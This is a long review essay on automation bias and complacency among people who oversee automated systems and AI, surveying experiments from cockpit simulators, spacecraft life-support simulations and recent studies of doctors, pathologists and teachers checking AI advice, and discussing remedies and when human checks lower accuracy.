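# Automation bias and complacency in human oversight of AI systems

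## What automation bias and complacency are, and the experiments that first showed them

Automation bias and automation complacency are two ways in which people who work with an automated system fail to catch its errors. Automation complacency occurs when a person monitors the system less than some standard requires, and so misses its failures or notices them late. Automation bias occurs when a person decides using an automated cue instead of searching for and weighing information, and so makes a mistake when the cue is wrong or missing. Psychologists developed both ideas between the 1970s and the 1990s, mainly by studying aircraft cockpits. The ideas have since spread to medicine, the military and the debate about AI, where many safeguards depend on a person noticing the system's errors.

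Complacency has the longer history. By 1976 NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects incident reports from flight crews, used the term to classify what had gone wrong. The coding manual defined it as self-satisfaction that may lead to a lack of vigilance, based on "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". These classifications were judgements made after the event, however, and Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, still found the term poorly defined. They were considering supervisory control, in which a machine runs the process and a person monitors it and steps in when needed. Researchers also use the term complacency potential for a person's tendency to attend less closely to a particular automated system. That tendency may not show in behaviour, so a high score on a questionnaire about it does not prove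 that the person missed anything.

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka set out the idea of automation bias in 1996, in work on decision aids, which are systems that alert a person to a situation or recommend what to do about it. In 1998 Mosier, Skitka and Heers described the bias as using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement" (a mental shortcut) for actively looking for information and thinking it through. This leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person fails to act on a problem because the automation did not report it. For example, when a parking sensor gives no warning, a driver reverses into a low post that is plainly visible in the mirror. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong automated recommendation even though other available information contradicts it, as when a driver follows a navigation app's directions into a one-way street despite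 a no-entry sign. Verification, or checking the aid's output against independent information before accepting it, would prevent both errors.

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley grouped monitoring failures and decision biases together as results of "misuse", by which they meant overreliance on automation. People can also rely on automation too little. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, cite experiments on algorithm aversion, in which people reject machine advice that is better than their own judgement, often after seeing the machine make a mistake. Making overseers more suspicious of automation may therefore reduce overreliance but lead them to reject good advice.

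How much room a person has for error also depends on what the machine does by itself. The usual yardstick is a ten-step scale that the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up in 1978 and that later writers reworded. The levels of automation run roughly as follows:

1. The computer gives no assistance, and the person does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
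4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then always informs the person.
8. The computer acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. The computer acts, and its own program determines whether to inform the person.
10. The computer decides and acts, and ignores the person.

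A human is "in the loop" at level 5, where the machine acts only if a person approves, and "on the loop" at level 6, where it acts unless a person stops it. Studies of complacency mostly look at machines that act on their own under supervision, while the early studies of automation bias look at machines that give advice.

### An engine monitor that sometimes failed

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, made complacency, previously a label used in incident reports, measurable in experiments. They ran two experiments with 40 people on a desktop flight simulation. In the first, participants did three tasks at once. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, transferred fuel between tanks to hold the main tanks at a set level, and had to catch anything missed by an automated monitor that watched the engine gauges.

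The 1992 report by Parasuraman and colleagues describes what is evidently this first experiment, with 24 adults. Sixteen times in every ten-minute block, a gauge pointer shifted away from its normal position. Usually a red warning light came on and the computer corrected the fault within four seconds. When the monitor missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press the right key. The monitor caught 14 of the 16 faults in every block for some participants and 9 in every block for others. For the rest, it alternated between those two rates from block to block. The researchers predicted that constant reliability would lead to complacency even when that reliability was poor. They based this on the psychologist Ellen Langer's argument that people form a fixed view of a device when they keep encountering it in the same way.

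The results supported this. Participants whose monitor had constant reliability detected 33% of its failures, compared with 82% for those whose monitor varied. The difference was not statistically significant in the first ten minutes, but it was significant in every later ten-minute block and grew as the sessions went on. Both groups had detected faults about equally well by hand during practice. They also did not differ at tracking or fuel management, so the group that detected more failures had not done so by neglecting its other tasks. There was no detectable difference between participants whose constant monitor caught 14 faults and those whose monitor caught 9, but this null result deserves less weight because each subgroup had only about six people.

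The experimenters told everyone to focus on tracking and fuel because the monitoring was automated, but in the same briefing told them to supervise the monitor and catch its failures. This complicates the word "complacency", because someone who rarely glanced at the gauges was partly doing as asked. The 33% detection rate is therefore hard to read as a plain measure of negligence, although the instructions can't explain the gap between the groups, since everyone heard them. The missed faults did limited damage while the monitor was running. If a monitor catches 14 of 16 faults and a person catches a third of the rest, together they still catch about 92%. The harm was greater in the last 20 minutes, when the experimenters switched the monitor off. The constant-reliability group improved once it had to do the job alone, but it still performed worse than the other group.

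In the second experiment, monitoring was the only task, and participants detected nearly all the failures whether the automation's reliability was constant or varied. They could therefore see the failures, but missed them when other tasks competed for their visual attention. Parasuraman and Manzey later built on this finding to explain both complacency and automation bias in terms of attention.

### A faulty aid beside accurate gauges

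Everyone in the first 1993 experiment had an automated monitor, so the experiment compared two kinds of automation. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who had an aid with people who had none, on the same events.

Skitka describes the experiment in *Automation*, a final report to NASA on this line of research. Eighty undergraduates flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes each. They tracked a target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map, and responded when a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and gave directives for responding to them. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong directive on another six. The experimenters told the aided group that the aid could fail in both ways and that the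 gauges and the map were always right. Afterwards, everyone in the aided group recalled that the instruments were accurate.

With the aid, participants missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%. Without it, they missed 0.18, or 3%. (Skitka's discussion gives the aided group's accuracy on these events as 65%, but her mean works out to 59%.) The scoring was lenient, since any response, even a wrong one, counted as noticing the event, but it was equally lenient for both groups, and the difference between them is very large.

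The commission errors are more surprising. Aided participants followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, or about 65%, even though a gauge or map that they knew to be correct showed otherwise. Nearly everyone followed at least one wrong directive, and 23% followed all six. On average, participants estimated the aid's reliability at about 82%, below its actual 94%, so they generally did not think it infallible. Participants who agreed that the aid had let them off-load responsibility followed more of its wrong directives, with a correlation of 0.66. They answered that question after the flights, so their sense of having off-loaded responsibility may have been partly a result of how they had behaved.

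Skitka and colleagues write in their abstract that people without the aid outperformed people with it, which is true of the events on which the aid failed. Over all 100 events, the aided group did better, averaging 88.67 correct responses to the unaided group's 83.68. The aid improved performance overall despite failing on one event in eight, and it concentrated the remaining errors on the events where it was wrong.

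Skitka also tested some obvious remedies on 144 students, some of whom worked in pairs. Adding a second crew member made no difference to omission or commission errors. Neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each directive, and telling people that they must verify did not reliably help. Training people about both kinds of error lowered the number of wrong directives they followed from 3.84 of six to 2.59, but did not change omission errors. One possible explanation, which Skitka's data do not establish, is that seeing a directive reminds people of the training, but they get no such reminder when the aid fails to report an event.

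### Airline pilots and the engine that was not on fire

The undergraduates had only a few minutes of practice, so their errors might have been due to inexperience. Mosier and colleagues therefore tested professional pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which electronic displays have largely replaced dials. In the simulator, the pilots missed 55% of the problems that the automation failed to report. When a false warning indicated an engine fire, every pilot shut the engine down, although the other indicators showed no sign of a fire.

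Afterwards, 67% of the pilots justified the shutdown by recalling at least one confirming sign that had not been there. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, calls this "phantom memory". She interprets it as evidence that experience can work against pilots by leading them to see what should accompany a fire warning instead of what is on the panel. The pilots may equally have acted on the warning without looking at anything else, then filled in the rest when asked to explain. A report given after the flight cannot establish which explanation is correct. Under both, an operator's own account is an unreliable way to establish what he or she checked.

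The 100% figure has no natural baseline, because people without an alarm system can't receive a false alarm from it. An earlier simulator study from 1992, recounted by Jovchevski and colleagues, comes closer to providing one. Mosier and her co-workers gave pilots either an automated or a traditional checklist for an engine fire. When the automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the healthy engine, 75% did so, compared with 25% of those using the traditional checklist.

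In the 1998 study, the experimenters also made some pilots accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect on errors. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. But Mosier and colleagues found that link only in a later analysis, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to report feeling accountable. Jovchevski and colleagues note that the more experienced pilots in the same study were more prone to omission errors.

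### When the advice is right and when it is wrong

Sarter and Schroeder (2001) measured both how much correct automated advice helps and how much wrong advice hurts. They had 27 pilots each fly 20 simulated approaches in which ice built up on the aircraft. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that reported where the ice was, and nine had a command display that told them what to do about it. Without an aid, the aircraft stalled (lost lift because the wing met the air at too steep an angle) in 30% of cases. The rate fell to 18% with correct advice and rose to 89% with wrong advice.

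If an aid is right with probability *p*, and pilots keep reacting to it as they did here, the expected stall rate is 18*p* + 89(1 − *p*) per cent. That is lower than the 30% rate without an aid only when *p* exceeds 59/71, or about 83%. An aid that is right four times out of five would therefore leave these pilots worse off than having no aid. Pilots might learn to distrust such an aid, which would change the break-even point. But the students in Skitka's experiment followed their aid even though they rated it as worse than it was.

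The pattern also appears outside cockpits. Alberdi and colleagues (2004) studied readers of mammograms who used software that marks suspicious areas on the image. Detection of cancers that the software had left unmarked was 46% among readers without its output and 21% among readers who had it. Reading mammograms doesn't involve a second task like steering, and Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera that found automation bias in several kinds of single-task medical work. These findings seem to conflict with the near-perfect detection in the second experiment of 1993. However, a faint tumour takes effort to find even with no other task, while a drifting pointer is easy to see for anyone who looks.

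### How far the early experiments reach

The automation in these studies failed far more often than working equipment does. The 1993 engine monitor missed two to seven faults every ten minutes, and Skitka's aid went wrong twelve times in little more than an hour, whereas automation in service may run for months between failures. Experimenters need frequent failures to have enough cases to count. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that complacency could still limit performance at reliabilities between 99% and 100%, but they had not tested this. The suggestion is plausible, since people who seldom meet a failure have less reason to look for one. The rates of 33%, 41% or 65% show that the effect occurs under laboratory conditions, but they are not estimates of how often a controller or a radiologist will miss an error on an ordinary day.

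Many of the participants were students with nothing at stake beyond course credit. Professional pilots erred at similar or higher rates, so the errors were not limited to students. But the pilots were tested in simulators, where a needless engine shutdown harms no one and where people may expect a planned emergency.

The hardest question to settle is why people follow a false directive. They may never have looked at the gauge, or they may have looked, seen the contradiction and trusted the machine more. Jovchevski and colleagues call the first "weak" automation bias and the second "strong", and they acknowledge that there is limited evidence on which of the two causes commission errors. The difference matters for both blame and remedies. More information on the screen will do little for people who did not look, because they need a reason or an opportunity to look. Those who looked and deferred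 need a better idea of when the machine deserves trust. Deference can even be reasonable if the machine has the better record. The error counts in Skitka's experiment fit both explanations. Participants there knew that the gauges were never wrong, so deferring to the machine was unreasonable, but that does not prove they failed to look. To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter has to record where people looked as well as which button they pressed.

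## Attention as the common cause: the model of Parasuraman and Manzey

Researchers at first treated complacency as a fault of monitoring and automation bias as a fault of judgement, giving a machine's output too much weight. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed both sets of studies and argued that complacency and automation bias overlap. In their view, most people who follow a wrong directive do so because they never took in the evidence, not because they weighed it badly. The students in 1993 similarly missed a drifting gauge because they were busy with other tasks. If that is right, similar conditions should produce omission and commission errors, and a remedy for one should often help with the other.

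### From complacency potential to error

The model starts from complacency potential, which depends on the person (for example, their attitudes to technology), the system (how reliable and consistent it is, and how much it does by itself) and the task (the workload, and what else needs attention).

Suppose a pharmacist uses software that screens prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations. Years of correct screening have given her a high complacency potential. On a quiet morning this may not matter, because she has time to read every prescription herself. When the phone rings and a queue builds up, her attention moves to the jobs that only she can do, and she reads the prescriptions less closely or not at all. She then loses situation awareness, the psychologists' term for an up-to-date grasp of what is going on. This has no consequences while the software is right. But if it fails to flag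 a dangerous combination, she dispenses the drugs, an omission error. If it recommends a substitute to which the patient's record notes an allergy, she makes the substitution, a commission error.

Two feedback loops then change her complacency potential. In the first, each uneventful day rewards her for saving effort, so she checks a little less. Other researchers had called this process "learned carelessness". In the second, she notices a failure, trusts the system less and checks it more. Since good systems seldom fail, the first loop operates far more often than the second. The model therefore implies that people will watch a system least when it has worked well for a long time.

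The model leaves out people who see the contrary evidence and knowingly side with the machine, because their attention has not lapsed. It also leaves out overseers who lack the knowledge to check, such as a doctor who cannot read a scan, because paying more attention would not help them. In their philosophical analysis, Jovchevski and colleagues similarly count contrary evidence as accessible only if a person with the expertise that the role requires could recognise it as contrary. But they also exclude errors that result from an unreasonable workload, which is one of the main causes in Parasuraman and Manzey's model. An overworked analyst who approves a wrong output out of exhaustion is therefore a central case for Parasuraman and Manzey, but Jovchevski and colleagues do not count it as automation bias because they are interested in what the operator did wrong.

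### Recording what people checked

To test the model, researchers need to know what people looked at before they decided. From 2008 onward, Manzey, Bahner and colleagues in Berlin recorded this with AutoCAMS, a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. When a valve or sensor fails, an alarm comes on and an automated aid proposes a diagnosis. Each reading that would confirm or refute the diagnosis stays hidden until the operator clicks on it, then appears for ten seconds, and the computer logs every click.

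In two studies from 2008, 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. Most of them had not opened all the readings they needed, and only a minority of those who did a full check made the error. This was good evidence for the model because it suggested that the errors came more from missing information than from weighing information badly.

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) trained 56 engineering students until they could identify every fault, then gave 42 of them an automated aid that diagnosed faults. They warned the 42 that the aid was not perfect and told them to check its diagnoses. The aid was right 18 times in a row and then wrong once. Eighteen of the 42 followed the wrong diagnosis, whereas one of the 14 students working without the aid misdiagnosed the same fault.

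Of the 18 students who followed the aid's wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading needed to see that it was wrong. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading when the readings did not fit the diagnosis, while those who missed it kept the same pace as when the aid had been right. Before the failure, the two groups had spent similar amounts of time per reading, so nobody could have predicted from the earlier logs who would make the error.

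The aid came in three versions. The first gave only a diagnosis, the second also recommended steps, and the third also carried out those steps if the student approved. Of the 14 students in each group, six, seven and five respectively followed the wrong diagnosis. These counts don't show the increase in errors with more automation that the model would imply, but the groups are too small to rule it out.

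### Not checking, not taking in, and discounting

Clicks alone could not show whether the 11 students had overlooked the contradiction or had noticed it and trusted the aid anyway. In a second experiment, with 88 students, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as each student accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, then asked which readings the student had opened and what those readings had shown.

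Eleven people accepted the wrong diagnosis. Six of them had checked only part of the necessary data. The other five had checked all of it, but four of these could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said the nitrogen flow had been normal, as the wrong diagnosis implied, but it had been much lower. Only one of the eleven knew that the data contradicted the aid, and he could not give a clear reason for following it.

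People can therefore make commission errors because they do not check, because they look without taking in what is there, or because they knowingly discount the contrary evidence. Poor memory in general does not explain the four mistaken reports, since only four of the 77 people who rejected the diagnosis failed to recall all the readings they had checked. But some of the people who made the mistaken reports may have registered the low flow and misremembered it once they had accepted the diagnosis, as may have happened with the airline pilots' "phantom memory" of a fire.

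Manzey and colleagues attribute ten of the 11 errors to lapses of attention. This strongly supports the model in this setting, but 11 is a small number, and the students had little reason to knowingly defer to the aid. They had learned how to interpret the readings, which unambiguously contradicted it. People may discount contradictory evidence more often when it is unclear or when the machine may have information they lack.

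The six who checked only part of the data showed weak automation bias, and the student who knew about the contradiction showed strong automation bias. The remaining four are hard to classify because they consulted the evidence but were not aware that it contradicted the aid. Jovchevski and colleagues associate weak bias with negligence and strong bias with deference, meaning that a person treats the machine's judgement as more authoritative than their own. Someone who carries out every required check but absorbs nothing from it fits neither description, and an auditor reading the click log would conclude that they had done the job properly.

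Jovchevski and colleagues' case for strong bias relies largely on newer experiments in which people form their own judgement before they see the AI's. This order makes people process the evidence first, which isolates deference well. But it also removes the lapses that produced most of the errors in AutoCAMS, so these experiments cannot establish how common deference is when the AI's answer comes first.

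### Whether it is a fault not to check

Calling any of this complacency assumes that people should have checked more, which the human-factors researchers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki challenged in 2000. Someone who divides their attention optimally among several instruments will rarely look at one that almost never fails, and will therefore miss some of its failures. A missed failure is not enough to prove complacency, so a researcher has to show that the person looked less often than the optimal strategy required.

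Suppose an aid is wrong once in 200 cases, and a check takes one minute and always reveals the error. If a missed error loses 60 minutes, checking saves an average of 60/200, or 0.3 minutes per case, which is less than the minute it takes. If a missed error loses 1,000 minutes, checking saves an average of 5 minutes per case, well over the minute it takes. In general, checking is worthwhile when *pL* > *c*, where *p* is the probability that the aid is wrong, *L* is the time lost to a missed error and *c* is the time a check takes. Here the break-even loss is 200 minutes.

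In practice, people who check inattentively can still miss the error, which weakens the case for checking. In the first AutoCAMS experiment, at most 35 of the 42 aided students fully checked the wrong diagnosis, and 11 of those who did accepted it anyway, so full checks failed at least 31% of the time. If the one-minute check in the example failed that often, a missed error would have to waste at least 290 minutes before checking was worthwhile.

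Parasuraman and Manzey replied that the AutoCAMS studies had addressed the objection, because they compared people's checks with a standard fixed in advance. The Berlin group had worked out which readings a person needed to check to confirm each diagnosis with certainty. But this standard requires complete verification and ignores the time and effort each check takes. Falling short of it shows that people checked too little to be certain, but not that further checks would have been worthwhile.

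The shortfall was also modest. In the first experiment, students opened 93.5% of the necessary readings while the aid was working. Some skipping may even have been sensible if judged only by time lost in the simulator. A student who sent a wrong repair order lost 60 seconds to the useless repair, plus the time needed to diagnose the fault again. If that came to two minutes, and the aid was wrong once in 19 cases, a perfect check saved about six seconds on average, roughly the time it took to open and read a value or two. The better argument for holding the students to the stricter standard is that the experimenters had told them to check, and that a failing air supply on a real spacecraft would have far worse consequences than a two-minute delay.

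Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, did include costs. They calculated the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, then applied the calculation to earlier data. People whose automation had constant, high reliability monitored less efficiently than others, so Moray and Inagaki's objection does not fully justify how they monitored. However, their monitoring became more efficient over time, the opposite of what learned carelessness would produce. Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that complacency did not explain the poor performance.

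The rational case for trusting a machine also depends on using the right value of *p*. Jovchevski and colleagues imagine a loan officer who thinks, without much confidence, that an applicant with an irregular income is creditworthy. An AI system rates the applicant as high-risk, and the officer defers to it because it has usually been accurate. But he knows that its data include too few people who live on casual work, so its overall record is a poor guide to this applicant, however unsure he is of his own judgement.

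### What the model implies for remedies

If attention is the cause, a remedy should work to the extent that it changes what people attend to. The results on accountability partly support this. Making pilots accountable had no significant effect in the 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues. But in the same research group's experiment with 181 students, those held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors. The results may differ because professional pilots already feel accountable for a flight, so an experimenter's instruction adds little.

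In Skitka's experiment with students, adding a second crew member did not help, but the co-pilots had other work to do. Skitka gave them 75 multiplication problems to work through during the flights, as a stand-in for navigation and radio work. According to the model, a second task like this draws attention away from monitoring. The experiment therefore leaves open whether a second person with no other duty would catch more errors.

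Parasuraman and Manzey state in their 2010 abstract that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Yet Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000, from what is evidently the same crew experiment, that training reduced commission errors, though not omission errors. The figures in Skitka's report to NASA support the 2000 paper. Students who learned about the two kinds of error followed fewer wrong directives, although they still followed 43% of them. The 2010 statement is therefore true in the sense that training did not eliminate the bias, but wrong if it means that training had no effect.

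Letting people experience a failure seems to work better than telling them about failures. In the second AutoCAMS experiment, half of the students received a wrong diagnosis from the aid at the start. When the aid was wrong at the end, two of these 44 students followed it, compared with nine of the 44 who had not seen it fail before. In the longer sessions, trust recovered slowly after the early failure, over about 20 correct diagnoses, but the students who had seen that failure still checked 97% of the necessary readings, against 92% for the others. So a person who reports trusting a system again may still be checking it carefully.

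This supports the part of the model in which a failure renews caution. The evidence for learned carelessness is much weaker. Trust rose during uneventful use, but the share of necessary readings that students checked did not fall significantly. Among those who had not seen an earlier failure, six of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and only three of 22 did so after 20. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the model predicts the opposite. But the longest sessions lasted only about two hours, and Manzey and colleagues point out that such habits usually develop over months and years.

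### One phenomenon or two

The evidence that complacency and automation bias have a common cause is mixed. In Skitka's comparison of people with and without an aid, those who felt they had off-loaded responsibility tended to make more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors. But in the crew experiment, training reduced only commission errors, which is hard to explain if both kinds of error come from the same lapse of attention. The AutoCAMS results cannot settle the question, because an alarm signalled every fault, leaving people little opportunity to make omission errors.

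*Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) compared the two more directly. Participants diagnosed faults in a simulated process, and some had an aid that worked perfectly for several trials. Then, without warning, the aid gave either no advice or wrong advice. Both failures made diagnosis slower and less accurate, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more. Wickens and colleagues treat the effect of missing advice as complacency and the effect of wrong advice as automation bias, and conclude that automation bias is the more serious problem.

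This is good evidence that the two failures differ in their consequences, but it does not rule out a common cause. A person who expects advice and gets none has a reason to start working on the problem, even if they have been paying little attention and need time to catch up. An equally inattentive person who gets wrong advice already has an answer, so they have no reason to start. Wickens and colleagues recommend that aids indicate when their confidence is low, which would give that person a reason to check the advice.

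## Experiments in which people check AI advice

The cockpit aids and AutoCAMS gave advice that people could check against clear readings. AI systems now advise on grades, diagnoses and medical images, where the evidence is often open to interpretation. People still follow AI advice when it is wrong. Few of the recent experiments include people who worked without advice, so it is harder to establish how much harm this does. Comparing only good advice with bad cannot separate the damage done by bad advice from the benefit of good advice.

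### Wrong advice compared with no advice

*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) came closest to repeating Skitka's comparison. In the last of its three experiments, 243 people classified 60 images of fictitious tissue samples by whether dark or light cells predominated. Two groups saw a simulated AI's recommendation above each image, and a third worked alone. The AI was wrong on ten images, all of the same type. People working alone misclassified 4% of these, while people who had the AI's advice and no warning that it might be wrong misclassified 35%. The task was easy and everyone could see the cells, so the advice must have caused most of the unwarned group's errors.

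This AI made performance worse over the whole session, whereas Skitka's aid had improved it. Across all 60 images, people working alone made errors on about 3%, and people who used the AI without a warning made errors on about 6.5%. The AI alone would have been wrong on 17%. After the researchers switched the AI off, people who had used it without a warning still misclassified 24% of images of the type it had got wrong, compared with 6% for people who had never used it.

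In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images, a routine part of their job. The experts assessed 20 images alone, then again two weeks later with predictions from a working AI model. Each expert's first estimates served as a baseline, and there was no separate unaided group. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the level that direct DNA sequencing requires. Of the 560 estimates made with the AI, 38 (7%) changed from right to wrong in line with a wrong prediction, and 29 changed from wrong to right in line with a correct one.

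The 7% understates how easily the experts were swayed, because the 560 include cases where the AI was right or the expert had been wrong from the start. But some of the 38 reversals may have had nothing to do with the AI. People who estimate the same image twice often give different answers, and no group repeated the task without AI to show how often that happens. On average, the AI brought estimates closer to the truth, even though it moved slightly more of them to the wrong side of the threshold than to the right side. Without time pressure, the mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. A ten-second limit did not make reversals more frequent, but reversals made under it ended up further from the truth.

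A randomized trial from 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for those with error-free recommendations, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the whole difference arose in the three altered cases, the doctors scored about 28 points lower on those cases.

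Nobody in this trial worked without AI, so its results cannot separate the harm done by bad advice from the benefit of good advice. If the doctors would have scored 74% alone, the bad advice did almost no harm and the good advice helped a lot, but if they would have scored 85%, the bad advice did a lot of harm and the good advice barely helped. The trial also measured only final answers, so it cannot show how often doctors abandoned a correct first diagnosis.

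*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a widely cited study by Dratsch and colleagues that has the same gap. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. Very experienced readers were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 80% and 20%. Experience therefore gave some protection, as it did among the pathologists, who relied less on the AI the longer they had practised.

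*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of doctors in a working clinic who had a chatbot's help with the notes of those who did not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart. This is some evidence that the doctors did not simply copy the chatbot's assessments, but it does not show that they would have caught a wrong one.

### Whether it matters that the advice comes from a machine

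People may follow bad advice from a colleague just as readily as bad advice from an AI. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos tested this in a preregistered experiment with 1,339 Greek teachers (*Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, 2026). Each teacher saw a student's exercise with five answers, already marked right or wrong, and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. In the harsh version, four answers were right, so the fair grade was 8. In the lenient version, one was right, so the fair grade was 2. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had suggested the grade and others that an algorithm had.

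When the suggested grade was too harsh, the teachers' own grades missed the fair grade by an average of 1.38 points if the suggestion was labeled as a colleague's and 1.58 points if it was labeled as an algorithm's. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, this error was 22% larger with the algorithm label. When the suggestion was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

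Every teacher in this experiment saw a suggested grade, so there was no unaided group for comparison. Each teacher also graded only once, so the experiment can't show how often a suggestion overturned a correct judgement. The 22% measures only the extra deference to a machine, and the full effect of the suggestion could be much larger. In the harsh version, the suggested grade was 5 and the fair grade was 8. Teachers closed only about half of that gap under either label, although they could work out the fair grade by counting the correct answers. However, teachers who had seen no suggestion might not have given exactly 8 either.

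Goulas and colleagues explain the result by arguing that strictness makes an algorithm look competent. The evidence for this is weak. They asked teachers about competence only after the grading, and teachers rated the algorithm as less able than the colleague in both versions. It is unclear why teachers would defer more to a grader they thought less able.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked how reliance changes with a person's background in AI, meaning their knowledge, familiarity and experience. Their preregistered experiment tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, who were members of the public rather than soldiers or officials. Participants had up to ten seconds to identify an aircraft as their own country's or an adversary's. They then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, which was randomly right or wrong, and could change their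 answer. In some rounds they received no recommendation and could not change their answer, so these rounds do not show how often people change their minds unprompted.

With AI advice, the predicted chance of changing an answer was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with low to middling levels, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as slight algorithm aversion among those with the least experience, automation bias among those who know a little, and then a levelling off towards appropriate reliance. The curve is well supported, but the interpretation goes further than the data. The figures count switches to correct advice as well as errors, and if a 20% rate indicates aversion, a 16% rate should indicate more of it. To show that knowledgeable people rely on AI appropriately, the researchers would need evidence that they follow right advice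 more often than wrong advice.

A follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), separated the two by giving the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and comparing them with 702 people of similar age and education from the original survey. The cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of the easier rounds that included AI advice, compared with 9.0% for the public. Counting only rounds in which the advice was wrong, the predicted rates were about 8% and 18%. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI explain the difference. However, the surveys took place three years apart, and background in AI did not significantly predict errors in their analysis.

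They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias. The 45% figure is doubtful because it seems to include rounds in which participants already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change. About as many rounds were analysed as there were easier rounds with AI advice in total.

### Warnings, explanations and deciding first

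The simplest remedy is to tell people that the AI makes mistakes. In Vicente and Matute's first experiment, with 175 students, those told that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong made errors on 13% of the images for which its recommendation was wrong. Those told that 80% were correct made errors on 20% of these images, and those told nothing on 29%. The difference between the two wordings was not statistically significant. In the second experiment, a general warning about errors and bias reduced the error rate from about 30% to 17%.

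The third experiment used the same general warning, but this time it made little difference while the AI was on. Warned participants made errors on 32% of the misleading images and unwarned participants on 35%. Once the AI was off, the rates were 15% and 24%. Neither difference was significant. Vicente and Matute conclude that warnings offer some protection against absorbing an AI's bias. That is plausible, but their best-controlled experiment gives little reason to expect a warning to stop people following bad advice as they receive it. Megalokonomou, one of the researchers behind the teacher experiment, argues in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that people need to see how and when their own judgement is likely to fail. This fits the AutoCAMS finding that experiencing a failure made people more careful.

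*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which an AI's explanations sometimes increased over-reliance, but reduced it when checking the AI's answer was easy compared with solving the problem from scratch. For example, an accountant can confirm an arithmetic mistake in an invoice in seconds if the AI points to the line. If the AI explains why a loan applicant is risky, the reasons may be as hard to assess as the application. According to Kahn and colleagues, Romeo and Conti's 2025 review of 35 studies found that the most effective designs prompt people to verify the output independently, and that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

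Another remedy is to have people decide before they see the advice, which *Trusting the Tool* also lists as a way to reduce over-reliance. This should help most if errors come mainly from lapses of attention. But the pathologists and the people identifying aircraft all answered first, and some still gave up correct answers after seeing the advice. This remedy also requires people to judge every case fully, which uses up much of the time that the AI was supposed to save.

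The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggested annotations and were less likely to correct wrong ones when doing so took extra work. An interface that lets people accept a suggestion with one click but requires a written justification for changing it is therefore likely to leave more errors uncorrected.

### When a human check lowers accuracy

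These remedies all make people more willing to resist the AI, which is a mistake when the AI is right. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and wrongly treated them as independent of what they already knew. The researchers conclude that, unless radiologists can overcome these mistakes, most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist assisted by AI.

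Suppose an AI handles 10,000 cases and is right in 95% of them. An overseer corrects 40% of the AI's 500 errors, which gains 200 correct answers, but also overrides 3% of its 9,500 right answers, which loses 285. Joint accuracy is 94.15%, lower than the AI's 95% alone. Checking improves accuracy only if the overseer overrides fewer than 200 of the right answers, or about 2.1%.

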